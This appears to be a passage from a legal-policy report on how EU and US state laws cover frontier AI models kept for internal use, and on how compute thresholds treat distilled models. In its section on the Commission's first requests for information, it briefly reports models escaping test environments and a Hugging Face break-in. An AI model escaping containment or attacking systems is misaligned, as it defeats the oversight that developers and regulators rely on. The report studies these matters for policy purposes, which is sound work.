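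EU data protection law offers a competing analogy that is better for developers. A recital of the General Data Protection Regulation gives scientific research a broad meaning that includes technological development, applied research and privately funded research. If a court applied that meaning to the AI Act, many more internal models might qualify. But the words "specifically" and "sole purpose" would still apply, and it is hard to see how a model that a company's engineers also use for products could satisfy them.

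A developer might try putting a general-purpose model inside an agent built only for science. The research exemption in Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", and Pistillo leaves open whether it applies if only the system was built for research. Developers have an interest in reading it that way, because the model could then fall outside the Act when used in that agent.

### When a developer plans to release the model later

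Much of this argument may be unnecessary for a model that its developer plans to release. The Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the same provider later does to the model, before or after release. Duties to assess and reduce risk apply throughout that lifecycle, including the months when only the developer's staff can use the model.

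This approach suits models that are used internally and then released, but it depends heavily on what the developer intends. The Commission's advice on the start of the new rules addressed providers training models "with a view to" placing them on the market. A developer that has no such plan, or says it has none, can claim that its case is different. Anthropic said only that it did not "currently" plan to release Model 2. Such a plan can change after months of heavy internal use, and the AI Office would then be looking at decisions the company had already made.

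The same rule could cover some models that are never released. If a developer makes two versions from one pre-training run, sells the weaker one and keeps the stronger one internal, the guidelines suggest that they are one model. The developer could not easily argue that its duties apply only to the version on sale. Whether Model 2 shares a pre-training run with any of Anthropic's products would therefore matter a good deal in deciding whether the Act covers it.

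### A coding agent in California and Dublin

Suppose an American company builds a coding agent around a new general-purpose model and has no plan to release either. In March it gives the agent to engineers in California, and in June to staff in Dublin as well.

In March nobody uses the agent in the EU, so the company has not put it into service there, and there is no European deployer. If the Dublin office uses code that the agent wrote in California, Article 2(1)(c) may bring the agent within the Act. Even then, this use of the code probably would not make the duties for general-purpose models apply. Under Recital 97, the company must have made the system available or put it into service for those duties to apply, and using the system's output in Dublin does neither.

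The company still couldn't be certain that the model was outside the Act. If the agent writes code that the company's European products depend on, the Commission might treat this as an internal process essential to a service. In its example of such processes, the Commission doesn't say where they must take place. But it does say that its examples have to fit the Act's definitions, which refer to the EU market. A model that nobody in Europe can use probably falls outside those definitions, but the Commission could plausibly argue the opposite.

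The company's position gets much weaker in June, when it gives its Dublin staff access to the agent. It is then supplying the agent for its own use in the Union, which counts as putting it into service. If the Dublin office is a separate Irish company, the American parent is supplying the agent to a deployer, which also counts as putting it into service. On Pistillo's reading, the model inside the agent counts as placed on the market from that day, even though no customer has had access to it.

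The company could reply that its Dublin office is only testing the agent. That might be convincing for a week or two, while a few engineers try it on sample tasks, but less so once the office relies on it to ship code. The scientific exemption seems very unlikely to apply because staff use the agent for product work. The company's best argument would be the exception for purely internal processes, but whether that applies depends on how much its products depend on the agent.

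The company could also remove Dublin's access. Its European engineers would lose a useful tool, but the company would be back in the much safer position it held in March. On this reading, whether the AI Office learns about one of the world's strongest models could depend on which offices have access to it.

### What the AI Office receives

The Act's toughest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". This is a risk that is specific to the most capable models and could have a large effect on the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to, for example, public health or safety. An internal model has little reach, but the July break-in at Hugging Face shows that such a model can still cause harm outside its developer. The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall in this category if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which a new frontier model's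 training will almost certainly exceed.

Companies can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta announced that it would not sign, according to UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission has told such companies to expect more requests for information and access.

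For a developer that has signed the Code and sells other models in the EU, the difference looks roughly like this:

| What the AI Office can expect | If the Act covers the internal model | If the Act does not cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Notification at 10^25 FLOP | Yes, within two weeks | No |
| Safety and Security Framework | Yes | Yes, because of the developer's other models |
| Risk assessment throughout the model's life | The developer must carry it out | No duty for this model |
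| Model Report | Probably, but untested | No |
| Technical documentation | On request | No duty for this model |

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or of knowing that it will. Since companies plan large training runs in advance, the Commission wants them to estimate the total compute before pre-training starts. The AI Office could therefore learn about a model meant for sale before it has been trained. But if a model only comes under the Act when staff in Dublin get access, the notice might arrive months after training finished.

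The notification also contains very little. The Commission asks for the estimated amount of computation, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the developer worked it out. It learns more if the developer disputes that the model poses systemic risk, because the developer should then submit actual or forecast benchmark results. A developer can't win that dispute by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission holds that they help manage the risk but don't change the model's classification. It could presumably say the same about a decision to keep the model internal.

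The AI Office receives the company's Safety and Security Framework whether or not the Act covers the internal model, but the Framework describes general procedures: how the company identifies risks, what levels of risk it accepts and who is responsible. Kwon and Casper cite the Code's description of it as "high-level". A regulator could read it without learning how capable the company's best internal model is.

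Measure 1.2 of the Code would reveal more if somebody checked the risk assessments it requires. Signatories must assess systemic risks throughout a model's life and run further evaluations when certain things change, such as the computing power used to run the model or its access to tools. They have also agreed to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This applies to use by their own staff if the Act covers the model. But each company sets its own risk levels under Measure 4.1 and judges for itself whether a change is big enough to matter, so a series of small changes might never lead to a new assessment.

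Under Commitment 7 of the Code, a company submits a Model Report when it places a model on the market. These reports contain the detail a regulator would most want, including evaluation results and a description of the model's capabilities. Kwon and Casper conclude that, for internal models, the AI Office will mostly have to rely on the framework instead. This is hard to reconcile with their own reading of Recital 97. If a model in internal use counts as placed on the market, the company should have to submit a report on it too. They may be right about what companies will do in practice, but on their reading of the law the AI Office would have good grounds to ask for the report.

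Reports on released models could also contain clues about hidden ones. They must explain how the released model helps to develop or evaluate other models. They must also outline the techniques that the company intends to use on the released model over the next six months, including any use of other AI models. The AI Office might notice that the planned improvements depend on a model that has no report. But the outline only has to be general, so the company could probably mention such a model without revealing much about it.

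The Code's duty to report serious incidents also runs through the whole life of a model, including the time before release.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

These duties had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. In the months before, it depended on what companies chose to offer. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos and still had no access to the model. OpenAI, meanwhile, had volunteered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber.

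The Commission can now demand information from providers under Article 91, evaluate models itself under Article 92, and request safety measures or order a model's recall from the market under Article 93. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office gained 38 more staff around the same time, and the Commission opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

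Some of these powers are awkward to use on an internal model. The Commission can't recall a model that was never on the market, so it would have to ask for safety measures instead. Demands under Article 91 must concern a provider's duties for its general-purpose models, and a developer could reply that it isn't the provider of a model it hasn't placed on the market. Kwon and Casper describe a similar circular problem in which a regulator needs information to show that it has authority but needs authority to get the information. Public disclosures can help by providing some of that information. Anthropic had published the existence of Model 2, so the Commission did not need a legal power to find out about it.

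The Commission sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August, less than a month after the powers took effect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that one set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data, while the other concerned safety, security, external evaluation and how companies monitor their models once they are on the market. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that they included OpenAI and Anthropic. Receiving a request does not mean that a company has broken the law.

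The safety requests followed incidents in which models escaped their test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Both companies had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). So the Commission was willing to act on what models did during internal tests. But the topics Mondaq lists are ordinary duties for models on sale, so the requests are weak evidence of whether the Commission thinks the Act covers a model that will never be sold.

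Comments by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, are mixed on whether the Act covers internal use. Arab48 reports that she defended the Act as covering a model's whole life cycle. According to cash.ch, she also told reporters that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A developer that keeps such a model for its own engineers would be following that advice, but the risks of internal use would remain.

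The Commission is building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models itself, and etailment reports that it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The Commission has not said which versions it would test. Companies that already have to show it a model before release might not object much to doing so a few weeks earlier. They have far less reason to hand over a model they never intend to sell, unless they accept that the Act applies to it.

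The guidelines of July 2025 still appear to be the Commission's clearest statement on internal use. A later study, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, deals with who inside a company should be responsible for managing systemic risk. It covers how to follow the Code and leaves open what counts as placing an internal model on the market. The Commission has promised to revise its guidelines as it gains experience of enforcement. It could also seek an answer by sending a formal request about a named internal model. The developer would then have to answer or refuse, and a refusal could give the EU's courts their first chance to decide the question.

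## What American laws require for internal use

California's SB 53 explicitly mentions internal use, whereas lawyers have to rely on a recital to argue that the EU's AI Act covers it. SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of its wording. All three laws require the largest developers to tell state officials about the risks of models that only their own staff use, but developers mostly decide how much to disclose.

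### What SB 53 asks of a model with no customers

*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the enacted text, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training such a model, whether or not it plans to sell it. The main duties on internal use apply only to a "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

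That revenue test easily covers OpenAI and Anthropic, but it is an odd way to regulate internal use. A well-funded laboratory with no product and no rich affiliate could train the world's strongest model and use it for its own research without having to give California any account of the risks, because it had sold nothing. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, and it could not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

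SB 53 defines deployment as giving a third party access to a model, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating it. When a large developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. It does not have to publish this report for a model that stays inside the company. A restricted release such as that of Mythos Preview seems to trigger the duty, since the chosen organisations were third parties using the model for their own work.

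Other provisions do apply to a model that stays inside. Every large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it handles catastrophic risk, and three of the required topics concern unreleased models:

- how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight (section 22757.12(a)(10));
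- how it reviews its assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally" (section 22757.12(a)(4));
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up the trained network, from theft and tampering (section 22757.12(a)(7)).

The law specifies which topics a company's framework must cover but lets the company decide what to commit to on each. Once the company publishes the framework, failing to follow it is a violation. Vague commitments are therefore safer for the company than precise ones, because they are harder to break.

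The definition of catastrophic risk limits all of these requirements. It includes risks from a developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so it covers internal use. But it only counts the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved both a cyberattack and an escape, but a company could still leave the risk of a similar incident out of its assessment if it reasonably believed the harm would stay below these thresholds.

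### One quarterly summary

Under section 22757.12(d), a company covered by the law must summarise "any assessment" it makes of the catastrophic risk from using its models internally, including those it doesn't plan to release, and send the summary to California's Office of Emergency Services. It must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which it can choose itself as long as it notifies the office in writing.

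The company also writes the summary, and SB 53 doesn't prescribe a form for it or require a particular person to sign it. Because the summary has to cover "any" assessment, a company that assessed nothing that quarter can argue that it has nothing to summarise. The main safeguard against this is the company's published framework, since a company that has promised to assess its internal models regularly must do so.

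The summary may leave out nearly everything an outsider would want to know about the model's abilities. The law does not require the summary to include the model's name, its training compute, its test scores, the number of agents running or the systems they can reach. A company could truthfully write that it had assessed its internal models, judged the catastrophic risk to be low and kept its safeguards in place. An official who read that could not tell whether the company's best model was a month or a year ahead of anything on sale. Anthropic's public report on Model 2 disclosed more than SB 53 clearly requires even in a confidential summary.

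The law prohibits a developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including in a summary, unless it made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time.

At the Office of Emergency Services, only staff with "a specific need to know" may see the summary. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports from developers but does not require it to review the summaries. Staff probably do read them, but the office would not clearly be breaking the law if it filed them unread.

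Even if the summary worries an official, SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the full assessment, test the model or halt its use. The office and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports and reports from employees to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause that allows this doesn't mention the summaries. Kwon and Casper say the clause lets California send reports to other agencies in general, which is broader than its wording. State officials may have another legal basis for sharing a summary.

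The public does not see the summaries, which are exempt from the California Public Records Act. The annual report that the office must produce from January 2027 covers only incidents, with the details anonymised. The office does not have to publish how many summaries it received.

A company that sends no summary risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue for. For a company just over the revenue threshold, that is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, whereas the European Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The law sets no minimum content for the summary, so a very thin one probably complies.

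SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A developer running an unreleased model for a federal agency might therefore have a lawful reason not to tell California anything about that work.

### What California took out of the bill

Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Newsom had convened a group of experts after the veto, and SB 53 followed their report. An earlier, stronger version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for models used internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from September 2025, lists the replacement of that requirement with confidential summaries among the changes legislators made to answer the bill's opponents.

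They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, along with the requirement for annual outside audits. In an earlier analysis, also titled *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the audits would not have started until 2030, to give the young AI auditing industry time to grow.

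SB 53 now lets a company remove trade secrets from the documents it publishes, along with anything that would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. Under those rules, a published assessment of a model like Model 2 might have been mostly blank. But the company would also have had to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely could. Researchers and journalists would at least have known that an assessment existed and could have asked about the gaps.

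### New York's registration and Illinois's audits

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the original article with one closely modelled on SB 53, so descriptions based on the bill the legislature passed in June 2025 are out of date. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

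The amended text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* improves on California's law in several small ways. A developer that wants to depart from the three-month schedule needs the agreement of a new office within the Department of Financial Services. That office may share the summaries with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the attorney general. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

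Large developers must also register with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The office will publish a list of those that have filed. A registration includes the company's name, addresses, major owners and three contacts, so officials have a named person to ask. It doesn't include information about the company's models, so it can't reveal one that nobody outside the company has heard of.

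The office's power to make rules under section 1429 could matter more. It may adopt regulations to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. Without new legislation, the office could try to require each summary to name the models in use, give their training compute and compare them with the company's released products. Developers might challenge such a rule, particularly if it required publication, because the act protects the confidentiality of the summaries. California's office, by contrast, can write regulations under SB 53 only to recognise federal incident-reporting standards as a substitute for the state's own.

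New York's law has a geographical limit much like the EU's. It applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. An internal coding agent used in a Manhattan office is presumably operating in the state. Even if the company kept the agent out of that office, the law might still apply if one team in New York helped train the model.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Capitol News Illinois (2026) reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, alluded at the signing to Mythos as a model its developer had considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic supported the bill and sent representatives to the ceremony.

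SB 315 is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in its client alert *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* puts the framework, the transparency reports and the internal-use summaries in the same section, and the auditor checks compliance with all of it. The auditor must therefore check whether the company sent its summaries and followed its own procedures for internal models. The company must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could well include the full assessments behind the summaries. Under SB 53, no state official has a clear right to see those assessments.

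The auditor still checks only whether the company followed its own framework. If the framework calls for one assessment of each internal model a year, and the company carries it out, the auditor should report that it complied, even if the company badly underestimated the model or controlled it poorly. The company may also make auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents or take notes. The state and the public both receive a redacted version of the report. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

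The three laws compare as follows on internal use:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Who receives the summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
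| Schedule | Three months, or another that the developer chooses | Three months, or another that the office accepts | Three months, or another that the agency accepts |
| Express power to share summaries with other agencies | No | Yes | No |
| Registration of developers | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year, for compliance |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

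### Three gaps and a circular problem

Kwon and Casper find three gaps in both European and American rules: the scope is unclear, the checks come at fixed times while the models keep changing, and regulators lack information. They wrote before Illinois acted, but their criticisms also apply to its law.

Their main complaint about scope is that neither California nor New York defines "extensively". The word could refer to how many people use a model, for how long, how deeply it is built into the company's systems or how much the company relies on its work. They overstate the problem by treating extensive use as the threshold at which duties begin. In SB 53 the word appears only in the provision on reviewing safeguards, and the quarterly summaries cover assessments of any internal use, however limited. But "internal use" is also undefined, so a company could describe a model's first weeks of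 real work as testing and assess the model later.

The timing problem is more serious. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January and its engineers fine-tune it every day through February. If the company judged each change minor, the summary it sends in March may still be based on the January assessment.

The short gaps between internal use and release in 2026 make quarterly reporting look even slower. A company could start using a model internally just after one summary and put it on sale before the next, when the public would know more about it than the office did. The summaries are better suited to a model that stays internal for months, like Model 2.

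Lack of information is the hardest gap to close. State officials receive summaries without the underlying evaluations, and no state body checks the summaries against what happens inside the company. Illinois's auditors will narrow this gap from 2028, but they will report on compliance rather than on what the model can do.

Kwon and Casper use a federal bill to show how this can become circular. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on the day Newsom signed SB 53, would set up an evaluation programme under the Department of Energy. Section 4(a) would require developers of advanced AI to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. This is far more than any state can demand. The bill would apply to anyone developing such a system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", which arguably includes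 a model that only does research inside a company.

Section 4(b) enforces the bill by forbidding a developer to deploy a system without complying. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing a system or giving access to it outside the developer's custody, so the ban doesn't affect a company with no plan to release its model. The department could still request the model's weights under section 4(a), but first it would need to know that the company had such a model. It could demand the information needed to find out only from a company it already knew to be covered. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill, and that nobody would notice unless an employee spoke up or the company eventually released it.

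This argument is convincing for a company that nobody has heard of, but less so for the handful of developers already known to train models of this size. Officials could suspect that OpenAI has an unreleased model without any secret information, especially after OpenAI has announced one. Under section 4(a), the department could ask each known developer for materials on every system above the compute threshold, whatever its name. A developer might refuse or answer incompletely, and the bill would give the department little leverage over a model that was never going on sale. For the largest companies, then, weak enforcement is a bigger problem than the circularity.

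### The case for light duties

There are good reasons not to require much more than the summaries. A full assessment of an unreleased model could reveal how a company trains and tests its models, which competitors would like to know. If the model is good at hacking, the assessment might also describe attacks that work. A state emergency agency holding such files for several developers would be an attractive target for foreign intelligence services. California's legislators kept the summaries confidential for a similar reason, saying that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident.

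These arguments support keeping the information secret more than they support keeping it short. A law that forbids officials to disclose a two-page summary could also forbid them to disclose the full assessment. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and medicines already handle commercial secrets. But a state would have to pay for secure facilities and for staff who could understand the assessments, and it may reasonably hesitate to do so for a handful of companies.

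Research freedom is a stronger reason for restraint. Much internal use is experimental, and some of it is safety research. Requiring official approval before engineers try a model on a new task would delay harmless work as well as dangerous work. SB 53 avoids this delay by not requiring state approval for experiments, but that also means the state cannot stop one.

Supporters can also argue that a weak law is easier to pass and can be strengthened later. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have done more. SB 53 had passed the state Senate 37 to 0, and by the following September it had Anthropic's support, although the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it. Within ten months of its signing, Illinois had copied most of it and restored the kind of audit that California had dropped, with a start date two years earlier than California had planned.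 This is good evidence for the strategy, but New York and Illinois also copied the confidential summaries with no minimum content, so states can copy a first law's compromises as easily as its strengths.

### Federal proposals and the threat to state law

State laws are a much weaker basis for oversight if Congress overrides them. SB 53 itself does not apply where federal law preempts (displaces) it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Since then, the Trump administration has tried to limit state AI laws without an act of Congress.

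An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also put states with "onerous" AI laws at risk of losing some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which some state AI laws would give way to federal rules. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, objects that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to do this (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a Colorado AI law, but Colorado replaced the law before any court ruled.

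The administration has also pressured states before they legislate. Utah considered a bill, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, that used the same 10^26 threshold and would have required large developers to publish safety plans. The White House told the state Senate's Republican leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

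The administration offers voluntary measures in place of state duties. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary government review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. The White House Accord of 29 September is an agreement between President Trump and six large technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Good internal controls could make an unreleased model safer. But the accord is not legally enforceable, so it gives officials no right to learn that such a model exists, and a signatory that breaks its promises faces no legal penalty.

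The main bill in Congress comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered their first draft in June. One safety group criticised that draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI. They introduced a version called the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its section 9(b) would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Depending on how courts read "new", the section might leave the existing summaries in place but stop states from making them more informative.

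On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would instead set minimum federal protections and leave more protective state laws in force. If the federal bill contained few requirements for internal use, a state's requirement for quarterly summaries would presumably count as extra protection. But she has not released the full text, and someone would have to decide which law protects people more when, for example, a federal rule requires more detail and a state rule requires more frequent reports.

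Trahan's party, the Democrats, won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* counts at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Trump can still veto their bills, and they have too few seats to override him on their own.

Keith (2026) reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that there was still no comprehensive federal law at the start of December. At the debate she covered, Fiefia objected to blocking state action for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that companies need one consistent national standard. Neither position settles how much a developer should have to disclose about a model it never sells, because a national standard could require full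 assessments of internal models or nothing at all.

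## What the law sees when only distilled models are sold

European and American laws impose most of their duties model by model. A developer that keeps a large teacher model for its own staff and sells only small models distilled from it therefore has several models to account for, and the ones on sale may look modest when measured on their own.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and only its own staff and agents use it. The developer then trains two student models from scratch, partly on the teacher's answers, and sells both in the EU and California. One is a general model that can chat, write and program, and the other is a narrow model that only turns speech into text. Training each student takes another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so together they use about 1.2% as much compute as the teacher.

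### Whether the students carry the teacher's compute

In the EU, a model that can generate language normally counts as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP, a figure that Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) still gave in July 2026. The AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP. Each student's compute is well over the first threshold but less than a third of the second. If the teacher's compute counted toward the students' totals, both students would be at about fifty times the second threshold.

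The text of the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models suggests that a distilled model does not inherit the compute used to train its parent. An annex on how to count compute lists "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation" among the items that a developer can leave out of the total for the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The count for the 10^23 threshold is narrower still, since it includes only computation that directly updates the model's own parameters. A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), claims instead that a developer that distills or quantises a model must count the FLOP that went into the original. (Quantising means storing a model's parameters less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run.)

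DLA Piper's reading does fit a student built from the teacher's own weights, for example by cutting out part of the network and training the rest. The guidelines would then require the developer to count the compute that produced those weights, and the general student's total would exceed 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Two students with the same abilities could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold, depending on whether they were trained on the teacher's answers or built from its weights.

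The guidelines give no reason for leaving out the teacher's training. The omission seems inconsistent with their general rule of counting all compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. The best defence is probably that students are usually weaker than their teachers. If a frontier teacher's compute counted towards every student's total, the Act would presume systemic risk for many small models, including some that can run on a phone.

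The Act can also put a model in the systemic-risk class without relying on its compute. A model belongs there if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The general student might qualify if it is about as good as any model on sale, but officials would have to decide whether to compare it only with released models or also with its teacher. Including the teacher would make the student look ordinary, so the developer could cite its own hidden model as a reason to regulate the student less.

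### What the teacher's answers cost

Developers can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but they must count the compute the teacher uses to generate training data for the student, unless the data are publicly accessible. They must count every forward pass, meaning each run of the model from input to output, even for answers they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100.

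This could push the general student over the 10^25 threshold. Training a large language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), according to the usual estimate, which is also in the guidelines. Generating text takes roughly a third of that. Suppose the teacher has 2 trillion parameters and uses all of them for every token. Generating each token takes about 4 × 10^12 FLOP. The general student is 7 × 10^24 FLOP below the threshold, so about 1.75 trillion tokens generated by the teacher would bring it to the threshold.

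If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, that text yields 175 billion tokens of usable training data. A student with 50 billion parameters would train on about 10 trillion tokens in a run of this size, so it would cross the threshold once the teacher had written just under 2% of the student's training data. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, which would reduce the compute needed to generate the answers and raise that percentage.

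Distillation can also use existing training text that the teacher didn't write. The teacher computes its probabilities for each next token in that text, known as soft labels, and the student learns to match them. Computing soft labels for all 10 trillion tokens would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the threshold. The guidelines don't mention soft labels, but their general rule seems to cover them.

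A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could use less of the teacher's output. It could also publish the synthetic data, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly available data, though competitors could then train on the data too. The guidelines also allow a 30% margin of error in estimates, so a developer could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25.

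Estimating the total accurately is also hard because, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) stresses, notification may be due before training is complete. At that point, the developer may not yet know how much of the teacher's output it will reject. The guidelines address this by telling developers to monitor the total throughout the model's life. An update that uses new answers from the teacher could therefore take the general student over the threshold after it has gone on sale.

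The count also depends on records that a developer may not have. The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) acknowledged that developers that buy synthetic data, or make it with another company's model, may not know how many answers were rejected. It proposed accepting reasonable estimates if the developer documented its method. This problem is much smaller in the invented case, because the developer owns the teacher model and can log its use.

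In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would not count any of the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data toward a model's training compute. The EU's Joint Research Centre published this study by outside experts but did not adopt its views. Erben and colleagues argue that generating such data is more like building a dataset than like training, because a developer can store the data for years and train many different models on it. The compute behind each sample also varies, since one developer may keep the best of 10 answers and another the best 1%. They mention UltraFeedback, a dataset made with 17 models, many with undisclosed compute use.

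They would, however, count soft labels, which they treat as part of training. Under their scheme, the general student's total could include 4 × 10^25 FLOP for soft labels but nothing for written answers, even though the same teacher produced both. They also recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP, and the general student would be below that either way.

The point about reuse is a good one, and the guidelines don't fully address it. If a developer trains five student models on the same answers, it is unclear whether the compute used to generate them should be divided among the students. The natural reading is that the full amount counts toward each student, since each needed all the data. Excluding that compute entirely seems worse, because it is the only part of the count that reflects the teacher model's size.

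### Why the narrow student escapes

The narrow student has thirty times the compute that normally indicates a general-purpose model, but it probably isn't one. The Commission accepts that a model can exceed 10^23 FLOP and still be unable to do a wide range of tasks. One of its examples, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech, is almost the same as this student. Others include models that only play chess, predict the weather or sharpen images.

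Adding the teacher's compute wouldn't change this result. The systemic-risk class contains only general-purpose models, so a transcription model stays outside it even at 10^27 FLOP. The rules for general-purpose models also don't require its developer to publish a summary of the training content or prepare technical documentation. The Act's separate rules for AI systems might still apply, depending on what customers use the tool for.

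It is harder to say whether a model that writes code is narrow. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office suggested that the rules might not apply to a developer that had trained a model only on code, since programming was a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines dropped that example and added in a footnote that text includes code. A developer would therefore have a weaker case that a distilled coding model is narrow than it had under the draft, especially if the model can also explain its work and plan a project.

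The exclusion depends on the range of tasks a model can perform, which is an imperfect guide to how dangerous it is. A student model trained only to find flaws in software might do fewer things than a chatbot but be far more useful to a criminal. Its developer could argue that it performs one task, and the Commission could reply that finding flaws requires reading, reasoning and programming across many kinds of software. The guidelines leave such cases to individual assessment.

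### Whether making training data is essential to a product

The teacher has no customers. Letting European staff use it may count as placing it on the market under Recital 97's integration clause, but the developer could still argue that it is exempt. The same recital says that the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

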